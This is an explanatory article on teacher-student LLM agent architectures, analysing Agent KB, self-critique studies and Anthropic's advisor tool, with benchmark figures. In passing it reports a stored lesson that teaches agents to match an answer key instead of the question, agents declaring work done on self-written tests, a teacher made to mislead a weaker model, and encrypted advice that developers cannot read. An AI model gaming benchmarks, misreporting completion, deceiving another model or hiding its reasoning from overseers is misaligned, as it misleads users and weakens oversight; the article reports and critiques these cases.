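# Teacher-student agent architectures: using a second model to review and correct an LLM agent's reasoning

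## LLM agents, their trajectories and the case for a second model

In a teacher-student agent architecture, one language model carries out a task while a second reviews its work and sends back corrections. The first model is an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly reasons, takes an action with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result. The second model is the teacher, though papers also use "advisor", "critic" or "supervisor" for much the same role. Agents now work through hundreds of steps without human supervision, and a mistake near the start can ruin everything after it. A second model might catch the mistake in time to fix it, or at least before the next attempt.

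### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt. The model answers with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, until the text grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

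Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (2022). These "thoughts" add text that later rounds build on, but they don't themselves affect the outside world.

A bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, once let usernames end in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The pattern appeared twice in one file, in a class for ASCII usernames and in a class for Unicode ones.

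An agent with this bug report might first search the repository for the code that checks usernames. The search returns a file name. The agent opens the file, finds the faulty pattern, edits it, then writes and runs a small test. The test passes, and the agent reports the bug as fixed. The agent's trajectory is the full record of such a run, including its reasoning text, actions, tool results and final answer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a sequence of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation.

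Now suppose the agent read only the top of the file and assumed the first class was the only one. It repairs that class, tests it and sees the test pass. Every later step makes sense under that assumption, and no observation contradicts it, but the line break still gets through in Unicode usernames. This example is invented, but the habit behind it is common. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents and found that they treat passing tests they wrote themselves as proof that the work is finished, although such tests do little to expose mistakes.

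### How an early error travels

The loop gives the agent a way to correct itself. As *SemaClaw* (2026) points out, an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can enter the next thought and redirect the run without outside help. This works only if such an observation appears and the agent uses it.

An agent's error sometimes comes to light many steps after it happens. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history is kept by the program git. At step 2, the agent's command to move into the folder failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. Git reported the problem only at step 23, when the agent tried to record the finished work and its current folder was not a repository.

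Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks, with a median length of 27 steps. They placed the decisive error at a median of step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. The runs used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The annotators knew that each run had failed when they identified the decisive error, which probably makes early steps look more important than they would have at the time.

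Rahman and colleagues found that agents' errors come in streaks. In software engineering runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, against 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this may be due to hard tasks, which produce several mistakes in a row whether or not one causes the next, and we can't tell how much from these rates alone. Their other counts are harder to attribute to task difficulty. After a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When no error message prompted it, the agent caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

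The most direct evidence for using a second model comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are rough. But if they are close to correct, a second model reading the trajectory could often have caught the error without new information.

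Newer models still have this problem. Cuadron and Gupta tested agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests on the same codebase, with each request starting from the code left by the previous one. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code.

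### What "teacher" means

The word has two older meanings in machine learning, and both still turn up in papers on agents.

In the first sense, a teacher is a model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, and it doesn't have to observe the smaller model at work. Rahman and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the teacher for Scout, a small model that looks for errors in trajectories. They gave Gemini trajectories with each step labeled correct or incorrect, and had it write out the reasoning behind every label. They then trained Scout to produce the same analyses, and followed this with a round of trial-and-error training. Scout is a student model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) change as it trains on a teacher's output.

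The other meaning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, paired a program that had already mastered a game with one that was just starting. The teacher has a fixed policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every state of the game. It watches each state $s$ that the student reaches, and in at most $n$ of them it may advise the action $\pi(s)$. It can't look inside the student. The problem is how to spend the advice, and Torrey and Taylor compared four rules:

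- Advise in the first $n$ states, when the student knows least.
- Advise only in important states. The importance of a state is $I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the teacher's estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If every action leads to about the same reward, advice there is wasted.
- Have the student announce its next action, and advise only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
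- Predict the student's next action from its past behavior, and use the prediction in place of the announcement.

In their tests on Mountain Car and Pac-Man, the effect of a given amount of advice depended on when the teacher gave it. They also warned that too much advice can hold a student back if the teacher and student differ enough. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds that as the student improves, the teacher may overwrite a student policy better than its own. Teachers of LLM agents face versions of all these problems.

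In the architectures considered here, the teacher reviews an agent's trajectory, during or after the run, and tries to correct that run or the next attempt at the same task. No model's weights have to change. Some of these systems also contain a "student agent" that, despite its name, is not trained. In Agent KB, the student agent drafts the initial plan, an execution agent carries out the task, and a teacher agent reviews. Imitation and reinforcement learning become relevant again when developers use a reviewer's corrections as training data.

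### Benchmarks and pass@k

Studies of such teachers report their results on a handful of standard test sets.

*GAIA* (2023) presents 466 questions that require reasoning, web browsing and tool use. Each has one definite answer, and Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues kept the answers to 300 private. The questions have three levels of difficulty. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across benchmarks, uses the public set of 165.

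SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and similar issues from Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code and must write a code change that passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because many of the tests rejected correct solutions and the leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

Deng and Da (2025) introduced a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, with 1,865 problems from 41 codebases. Some of the problems would take a professional days to solve. Scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI at first recommended the benchmark as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

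ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of a household. The agent types commands to complete six kinds of chores, which *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) lists as put, clean, heat, cool, examine and put two.

HotPotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

Scores on these benchmarks often take the form pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on a GAIA system, calls this Pass@N. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all tasks. With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 8$, the chance is 99.6%.

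Real gains are smaller, since an agent fails some tasks nearly every time. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, average pass@1 was 51% and average pass@8 was 71%. Retrying alone still added 20 points, so when a teacher's correction comes with a fresh attempt, some of the improvement may come from the retry. Pass@k also counts a success even if nobody could have told which of the $k$ answers was right.

### The argument for a teacher

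Agents miss their own errors, so another model should check them. Put like that, the argument sounds almost too obvious to need defending. It actually rests on five premises:

1. The teacher knows or sees something that the agent does not. It might be a stronger model, have access to records of similar tasks, or simply read the trajectory without being committed to the plan. It might also have privileged information: facts that the designers give to the teacher and hide from the agent, such as the true state of the environment.
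2. The teacher can find the error. General knowledge of the task isn't enough for this. In the Django example, the teacher would have to notice that the agent never read the rest of the file, in a record where every visible test passes.
3. The teacher speaks at a useful moment. Some rule or judgement, the trigger, decides when it steps in. If it waits for clear evidence, the damage may be done, and if it steps in early, there may be little to go on.
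4. The agent follows the correction, and follows it properly. An intervention can be a message, which the agent may ignore or misread. It can also be more forceful: the teacher may block or replace an action, roll the run back to an earlier state or impose a new plan.
5. The runs rescued outweigh the runs spoiled and the added cost. The recovery rate is the share of runs that would have failed and succeed once the teacher is added. The disruption rate is the share that would have succeeded and now fail.

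The first four premises compound. If a teacher finds the error in half of the failing runs, speaks in time in half of those, and gets the agent to follow its advice in half of the remainder, it rescues at most one failing run in eight. The teacher also reads runs that are going well, and even these usually contain something to object to. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Suppose an agent alone solves 80 of 100 tasks. A teacher that rescues 5 of the 20 failures but spoils 4 of the 80 successes gains one task, and the second model has to run on all 100.

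One of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments tests the argument under conditions where its early premises hold by design. After each failed request, the agent was told that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code. Hidden tests had checked the code, so the failure was real and the message gave the agent information it lacked. The message also arrived before the next request could build on the broken code. A teacher model has no such tests unless somebody supplies them. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the agent. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. The repairs also did some damage, raising the share of chains in which a test broke by 3 to 9 points.

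## Agent KB: a student agent, an execution agent and a teacher agent

Agent KB is a store of written lessons about earlier tasks. Two helper agents, the student and the teacher, search it on behalf of the execution agent. In *AGENT KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the student agent looks up similar tasks in the store and bases its plan on them. The teacher agent then searches the store for lessons relevant to the mistakes it finds in the execution agent's run. One language model can fill all three roles, in which case the store still gives the teacher information that the execution agent lacks.

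### What the store holds

Each experience in the store is a tuple, $E = \langle \pi, \gamma, S, C, R \rangle$:

- $\pi$ is the problem: the type of task, the form of its input and its constraints.
- $\gamma$ is the goal, such as what a correct answer must look like. It is optional.
- $S = \{s_1, \dots, s_n\}$ is the solution, as a series of steps general enough to apply elsewhere. It can include ways in which an attempt went wrong.
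- $C$ is the context, such as the subject area and the difficulty. It is also optional.
- $R$ is a set of links to other experiences, for instance to another solution of the same problem. Tang and colleagues left it out of the system they tested.

The actual records are simpler than the notation. Each has a question, a plan and a short piece of advice, and some also have a separate plan and advice for a sub-agent that searches the web. There are about 6,500 records for general questions and 3,000 for programming, drawn from seven datasets, none of which is GAIA or SWE-bench.

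Tang and colleagues describe a language model that distills Agent KB's experience records from logs of real runs. But the prompt in their appendix gives the model a question and its correct answer, then asks it to simulate an agent's plan, make up a realistic error and write advice that would help. A record made this way contains a model's guess at what could go wrong rather than experience from a real run.

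GAIA also influenced the store indirectly. Three computer science students read logs of an agent's attempts at GAIA tasks. They turned the good attempts into general instructions, tried to repair the failed ones by hand, tested the results on similar GAIA tasks and kept the best 80. The model then used these 80 as examples when generating records for the other datasets. The students presumably worked with GAIA's public tasks, on which Tang and colleagues also evaluated the system.

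### The protein example

In the paper's opening example, an agent must open a protein's file from the Protein Data Bank and calculate the distance between the first two atoms in it. Lines that begin with ATOM describe the protein's own atoms, HETATM lines describe atoms of other molecules, such as water, and ANISOU lines describe how an atom vibrates. Without Agent KB, the agent took the first two lines of any of these types, measured the distance between an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom, and reported 0.961 ångströms. With Agent KB, it used only the ATOM lines, and the first two were a nitrogen and a carbon in the protein's backbone. It checked the distance against the usual length of that bond and correctly reported 1.456 ångströms.

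This is a good example of a useful lesson because it contains a fact about the file format that the agent didn't know or didn't apply, and a check that would catch the same mistake in other files.

The appendix has a second lesson, drawn from a log of what appears to be the same question. The question asks for a distance in ångströms "rounded to the nearest picometer". In that run GPT-4.1 answered 1.46, but the answer key has 1.456. The lesson is therefore to keep three decimals and not round further. But a picometer is a hundredth of an ångström, so 1.456 rounded to the nearest picometer is 1.46, and the lesson would teach agents to match the key instead of following the question. An agent that retrieves this advice will score better on this benchmark question but worse on the next one that does require rounding.

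### The two algorithms

Both helper agents follow a cycle that Tang and colleagues call reason-retrieve-refine, in which they think about the case, search the store, and adapt what they find. The student agent's algorithm takes a query $Q$ and the store $\mathcal{K}$ as input.

1. Parse $Q$ into a problem $\hat\pi$ and a goal $\hat\gamma$.
2. Reason: write down first thoughts $\mathcal{T}$ about how to solve it.
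3. Retrieve: score every stored experience $E_i$ for relevance and keep the best $k$, $\mathcal{E}_w = \text{top-}k\,[\alpha \cdot \phi_r(E_i, \mathcal{T}, \hat\pi, \hat\gamma)]$.
4. Refine: combine the retrieved workflows with $\mathcal{T}$ into a plan $\Pi$.
5. Execute $\Pi$, and return the trajectory $S$ together with the plan.

The weight $\alpha$ in step 3 multiplies every score equally, so it can't affect which experiences rank highest. In the appendix, $\alpha$ does affect the ranking, because the score is a weighted average of two terms, $\alpha \cdot \sigma^{\text{text}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \sigma^{\text{sem}}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The second compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. By default the system retrieves three experiences.

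The teacher agent's algorithm takes the query, the trajectory, the plan and the store.

1. Reason: summarize the trajectory $S$ into a shorter series of steps $\mathcal{Z}$.
2. Retrieve: compare each step $s_i$ in the summary with the solution steps $S_j$ of every stored experience, add up the similarities, and keep the best $m$, $\mathcal{E}_s = \text{top-}m \sum_{s_i \in \mathcal{Z}} [\alpha \cdot \phi_r(s_i, S_j)]$.
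3. Refine: adapt these experiences to the trajectory at hand.
4. Turn the result into guidance $\Gamma$ for the query.

The accompanying text describes error detection, which this algorithm omits. The teacher goes through the trajectory and lists each faulty step with the type of error and its cause. In the appendix, the search then uses only the faulty steps. It matches each one to the closest step in a stored experience, so an experience ranks high if it contains a similar step for each faulty one.

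The student and teacher agents both retrieve complete records, although the student is supposed to retrieve whole workflows and the teacher step-level lessons. The difference is in how they search. The student matches its query against the problem $\pi$, while the teacher matches the trajectory against the solution $S$.

The design therefore depends on whether the teacher can tell which steps are faulty, but it provides only a prompt for this. For GAIA, the teacher must find "the causes of the agent's incorrect responses", and for code, it must explain why the patch failed. Both prompts are written as if the run had failed, so a teacher that follows them has to come up with a fault even when the run succeeded.

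A worked example in the appendix applies both algorithms. The task is to find the EC numbers, which are codes for enzymes, of the two chemicals most commonly used in the virus test in a 2016 paper about two viruses in Uganda. The student agent retrieved a record about a database of phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and wrote a nine-step plan. The run returned the same EC number twice. The teacher then retrieved a record about peptides that bind to a receptor, which contained advice to break the question down and clarify its biological context. In its guidance, the teacher stressed that the agent should look for enzymes. On the second attempt, the agent named two different enzymes and gave both numbers.

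Tang and colleagues credit the teacher's clarification. It may have helped, but the fourth step of the student agent's original plan already included an instruction to focus on enzymes. In the second run, the agent named two enzymes that it "suspected" such tests use, and it could have made the same guess on a retry without the teacher's help.

### Two attempts against one

In the algorithms as printed, the student agent retrieves workflows and writes a plan before anything runs. In most of the experiments, though, the execution agent first attempts the task alone, then the student and teacher agents search the store and write feedback, and the execution agent tries again. The student agent's advice, like the teacher's, therefore arrives after a complete run, and the system gets two attempts at every task while the baseline agent gets one.

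Tang and colleagues tested three versions of this procedure on the 165 public GAIA tasks. The execution agent was an extended version of smolagents, an open-source agent framework. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| Setting | What happens | Needs the answer key during the run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | One attempt | No | 91 (55.15%) |
| Blind retry | Feedback and a second attempt on every task; the second answer counts | No | 101 (61.21%) |
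| Retry of failures | Feedback and a second attempt only on tasks that failed | Yes | 111 (67.27%) |
| Enhanced, three attempts | As above, with better retrieval and corrected answer formats; any of three answers may be right | Yes | 122 (73.94%) |
| Agent alone, three attempts | Any of three answers may be right | No | 113 (68.48%) |

Blind retry is the only one of the three that an ordinary user could copy, because the helper agents don't know whether the first answer was right. The full system solved 25 of the 74 tasks that the agent alone failed, a recovery rate of 34%, but failed 15 of the 91 that the agent alone solved, a disruption rate of 16%. The net gain was ten tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system recovered 22 tasks and lost 11, for rates of 32% and 11%.

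Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models ran at temperature 1.0 and two runs without Agent KB would also have disagreed on some tasks. If Agent KB had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 22 to 11 about 8% of the time. I think most readers would agree that the gains are more likely real than not, but either result alone is weak evidence.

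The results are less consistent once the other models are included. The table gives the percentage of GAIA and SWE-bench Lite tasks solved in the blind-retry setting. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench runs used OpenHands, another open-source agent framework, with a limit of 50 or 100 steps.

| Model | GAIA, alone | GAIA, Agent KB | SWE-bench Lite, alone, 50 steps | SWE-bench Lite, Agent KB, 50 steps | SWE-bench Lite, alone, 100 steps |
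|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.06 | 46.67 | 16.33 | 20.33 | 26.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.15 | 61.21 | 24.33 | 28.33 | 28.67 |
| o3-mini | 32.12 | 29.09 | 23.00 | 31.67 | 29.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.79 | 65.45 | 30.00 | 46.67 | 41.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.70 | 50.91 | 24.33 | 26.67 | 30.00 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 35.76 | 41.82 | 18.33 | 20.67 | 25.67 |

o3-mini solved five fewer GAIA tasks with Agent KB than without it. On SWE-bench Lite, all six models improved, and o3-mini had one of the largest gains, from 23.00% to 31.67%, or 26 more tasks.

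The last column suggests that much of that improvement comes from extra steps. With no store and no teacher, o3-mini solved 29.33% of the tasks when it could take 100 steps. If the 50-step limit applied to each attempt, Agent KB also had up to 100 steps per task over its two attempts, and its advantage for o3-mini shrinks to seven tasks. For four of the six models, the agent alone with 100 steps beat Agent KB with 50. Agent KB's largest lead in this comparison was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 46.67% against 41.33%. When both had the 100-step limit, Agent KB was ahead by 3 to 7 points for every model, though it again had two attempts.

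### Knowing which runs failed

Retrying only the failed runs avoids the risk of spoiling a good one, but it requires knowing which runs failed. Tang and colleagues used the answer key to identify them, and they give this as a reason for using GAIA's public tasks, whose answers are available. A person who needs an agent to find an answer doesn't normally have it already. For code, a good set of tests could identify the failures.

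With GPT-4.1, this setting solved 20 more tasks than the single-attempt baseline. A plain retry of the failures would have solved some of those too, and the three-attempt score helps estimate how many. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, a second attempt adds $p(1-p)$ to its chance of success and a third adds $p(1-p)^2$, which is no larger. The agent alone solved 91 tasks with one attempt and 113 with three, so the second attempt should account for at least half of the 22 extra tasks. A plain retry would therefore solve roughly 102 tasks or more, so the feedback would account for at most about nine of the 20 tasks gained in this setting.

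The paper's largest gain for GPT-4.1, 18.79 points, compares the enhanced system given three attempts with the agent alone given one. When both get three attempts, the enhanced system scores 73.94% and the agent alone 68.48%, a difference of nine tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same comparison gives 75.15% and 72.73%, a difference of four tasks. These differences can't be attributed to the teacher alone, because the enhanced system also corrects the format of its answers.

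Tang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025. The new abstract replaces the student and teacher with "planning" and "feedback" stages, and adds a "disagreement gate" meant to stop retrieved knowledge from disrupting the agent's reasoning. It still compares a score from three attempts (73.9%) with a score from one (55.2%).

### Removing one part at a time

To see which parts matter, Tang and colleagues removed them one by one, using GPT-4.1 and blind retry on GAIA. They report percentages. Converted into tasks, the results look like this:

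| Version | All (165) | Level 1 (53) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91 | 36 | 46 | 9 |
| Full Agent KB | 101 | 42 | 50 | 9 |
| No student agent | 98 | 40 | 49 | 9 |
| No teacher agent | 98 | 39 | 50 | 9 |
| No reasoning before the search | 99 | 41 | 49 | 9 |
| No retrieval | 95 | 39 | 47 | 9 |
| No refinement | 91 | 37 | 46 | 8 |
| Raw workflows instead of structured experiences | 96 | 39 | 48 | 9 |

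The original abstract calls refinement the most critical part because removing it causes a 3.85% drop on Level 3, which is one task. The overall result is better evidence for this conclusion, since the entire gain of ten tasks disappears without refinement. Giving the agent unedited records from the store did not improve its results, even with a second attempt.

Without the teacher, the system solved three fewer tasks, all at Level 1, the easiest level. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. It is also unclear whether the agent still got a second attempt in this test. If it didn't, part of the difference may come from losing the retry rather than the teacher's feedback. On the 26 hardest tasks, where long runs give an early error the most room to spread, the full system solved as many as the agent alone.

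The size of the store seems to matter more. The system solved 94 GAIA tasks with 100 randomly chosen records, 97 with 500, and 101 with the full store. On SWE-bench Lite, it scored 24.67% with 100 records and 28.33% with the full store, compared with 24.33% for the agent alone. The helper agents' model mattered less. On GAIA, in the setting where the system retries failed tasks, it scored about 70% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both helper roles and 67.27% with GPT-4.1. These results fit the idea that the benefit comes from what the helpers can look up, though the differences are again only a few tasks each.

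The comparison between hand-written and generated lessons is too inconsistent to use. Its baseline scores are GPT-4.1's, but its Agent KB scores match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On SWE-bench Lite, hand-written lessons score 55.67% in one table, above the generated lessons, and 44.00% in another, below them.

### What the teacher costs

The teacher itself costs very little. For one pass over the 165 GAIA tasks with GPT-4.1, Tang and colleagues report about \$84 for the execution agent, \$1.41 for summarizing the logs, \$0.13 for the student agent and \$0.14 for the teacher. Generating the store had a one-time cost of about \$11. The second attempt is the expensive part and could cost as much as the first. Tang and colleagues don't state whether the \$84 covers one attempt or two.

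The token counts behind these prices suggest that either the table is wrong or the teacher was working from very little. The execution agent generated about 42,000 tokens per task, but the summaries come to about 10,000 tokens for all 165 tasks, or some 60 tokens per run, which is two or three sentences. The teacher's input averages 270 tokens, about half the length of one of the 512-token records it is supposed to retrieve. If the table is right, the teacher could hardly have located a particular faulty step, and its advice would have had to be fairly general.

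### Later tests

The experiments used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which have since been replaced by much stronger ones. Later work on Agent KB comes mainly from researchers studying agent memory, who treat it as a memory store to compare against and give little attention to its teacher agent.

*MemScope* (2026) lists scores of 48%, 58% and 68% for Agent KB with GPT-4.1, given one, two and three attempts at xBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 Chinese questions that need extensive web searches. It also repeats Agent KB's original GAIA scores by number of attempts, but places the blind-retry result of 61.21% under one attempt. *MemScope*'s own memory system raised the single-attempt GAIA score of another agent, running on DeepSeek V3.2, from 60.61% to 83.64%. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but this gain is far larger than any Agent KB achieved on GAIA when the number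 of attempts was the same with and without it.

*AutoMem* (2026) reports less favorable results for Agent KB, with scores of 64.3% on GAIA, 40.0% on xBench-DeepSearch and 68.9% on WebWalkerQA, a test of web navigation. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable routines from past runs, scored 67.3%, 71.0% and 72.4%, at less than a third of the cost per GAIA task. After rounding, Agent Workflow Memory's scores match those in *MemEvolve* (2025), which also tested an agent with no memory and got 69.09%, 69.00% and 71.18%. The matching scores suggest that the two papers used the same setup. If so, Agent KB lowered the agent's scores on all three benchmarks, including a drop of 29 points on xBench-DeepSearch. Five of the seven existing memory systems in *MemEvolve* also scored below the agent with no memory on GAIA.

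In *AutoMem*'s test, the agent with Agent KB took about 10 steps per GAIA task, roughly as many as the agent without memory took in *MemEvolve*. So it probably made no second full attempt, and perhaps no teacher reviewed the first. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the stored lessons than against reviewing a run and trying again.

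## What the teacher has that the execution agent lacks

Agent KB's teacher could look things up in a store of lessons. A teacher that reads only the agent's own record needs some other advantage. Together with stored lessons and the like, there are four candidates:

- Greater capability: the teacher is a stronger model and would make fewer mistakes on the task itself.
- Extra information: the teacher has test results, stored lessons or other facts that the agent hasn't seen.
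- A fresh context: the teacher reads the run from outside, without the plan and assumptions that the agent built up along the way. It can be the same model as the agent.
- Different errors: the teacher is no better than the agent overall but goes wrong in other places.

Most real teachers have several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a gain.

### Self-review

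The cheapest reviewer is the model that did the work, but in 2023 this looked like a bad idea. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Agent KB also relied on the answer key when it retried only the failed runs.

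Newer models do better. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered a question, criticized its answer and tried again, for up to 20 rounds. For comparison, the models also went through the rounds without criticism. Average accuracy on coding problems was 66.4% without self-criticism and 73.4% with it, and on math and knowledge questions it was 62.5% and 67.1%. These averages use each model's best score over the rounds, and a user without the answers wouldn't know which round to pick. That advantage applies to both versions, so the difference between them is still informative.

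For agents, the best evidence comes from *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a critic that reads a coding agent's run every few turns, and also when the agent seems stuck or reports that it has finished. The critic was the agent's own model, a Claude model or GPT-5.6 Sol. It gets a shortened record of the run and can't execute commands or open files, so when it is the same model as the agent, its only advantage is a fresh context. On DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, this self-critic raised the scores of two agents, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 6.2 points each. The Claude critic raised neither score by more than that. With GPT-5.6 Sol as critic, Qwen3.8-27B gained 8.9 points.

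Mei and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from prompting a model, at the right time, to use knowledge it already has. This fits the earlier finding that agents often have evidence of their mistake but don't act on it. However, the self-critic also uses extra computation, which the comparison doesn't control for. When Opera objects as the agent tries to finish, the objection replaces the attempt to finish, so the agent has to keep working. Some of the 6.2 points may come from that extra work.

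Self-criticism helped weak agents much less. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the test, gained at most 2.7 points from criticizing itself and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's criticism, excluding DeepSWE, where it solved nothing with any critic. A model that misunderstands the task will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the run.

### Extra information

Tu and colleagues also replaced the models' self-criticism with external feedback. On coding problems, they gave the model the results of running its answer against the public tests. This raised average accuracy to 75.0%, only 1.6 points higher than with self-criticism. On the other questions, they told the model whether its answer was right, and accuracy rose to 75.1%, 8 points higher than with self-criticism.

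The gain on code is small, probably because a wrong program can easily pass a few public tests. The larger gain is an upper limit because it requires the answer key. On multiple-choice questions, part of that gain comes from elimination, since each "wrong" rules out an option.

An agent's teacher can get information by running tests, searching stored experience, as Agent KB's teacher does, or receiving privileged information. In the training method LEAP, for example, the teacher sees the environment's hidden state. A teacher can also learn the agent's habits. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trained an advisor on an agent's past failures, and its advice raised the agent's score on financial research questions from 52.9% to 56.6%.

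Extra information is the easiest of the teacher's advantages to justify, because it doesn't depend on how capable the teacher is. A failing test, for example, is evidence of a mistake no matter which model reports it.

### Greater capability

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had one language model explain questions to a weaker one. The teacher could step in only a limited number of times, like Torrey and Taylor's game-playing teacher, so it estimated how much an explanation would help before giving it. The explanations improved the weaker model's answers, including those to later questions the teacher hadn't explained.

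When Saha, Hase and Bansal made the teacher deliberately mislead the weaker model, the weaker model's performance fell to chance. A model that can't solve a problem often can't detect the errors in a bad explanation of it either. A large gap in capability therefore increases both the help and the harm a teacher can do.

### The advisor tool

In April 2026 Anthropic released a product built on the capability gap. A cheaper model carries out the task and can consult a more expensive one along the way. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation, describes what happens in a consultation:

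1. The developer adds the advisor to the execution agent's list of tools and chooses the model behind it. The agent decides when to call it, as with any other tool.
2. The call contains no question. The agent only signals that it wants advice, and anything it tries to add never reaches the advisor.
3. Anthropic's server collects the full transcript, including the standing instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the agent has written so far in the current turn. It passes this to the advisor as quoted material, along with separate instructions.
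4. The advisor thinks and writes its advice. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test.
5. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and adds only the advice to the agent's transcript, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The agent then continues.

The advisor therefore has greater capability and a fresh context, but no extra information. In the Django example, the transcript showed that the agent had read only the top of the file. The advisor could tell the agent to read the rest, but could not detect the second occurrence of the faulty pattern.

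Some advisor models, including the newest Opus, return their advice encrypted. The agent receives it in plain text, but the developer can't read it, which makes it harder to work out why the agent changed course during a run.

### Scores and costs

Anthropic's launch announcement, *The advisor strategy* (2026), reports results for its two cheaper model lines, Haiku and Sonnet, with Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with the advisor than without it and cost 11.9% less per task. However, Sonnet alone could think before answering, while the advised Sonnet had thinking turned off and a special prompt on how to use the advisor. Some of the saving may therefore come from turning off thinking, and some of the gain from the prompt.

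The Haiku 4.5 result is a cleaner test of the advisor, because both versions ran with thinking turned off and without the special prompt. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web research questions, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. The pair still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less.

Anthropic later tested Sonnet 5 with Fable 5, a model above Opus, as its advisor. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost, with roughly one consultation per task. Krohn gives the underlying scores for 482 tasks in the podcast episode *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*. Fable's 92% is much higher than the benchmark's usual scores, so the 482 tasks may be an easier or cleaned-up subset.

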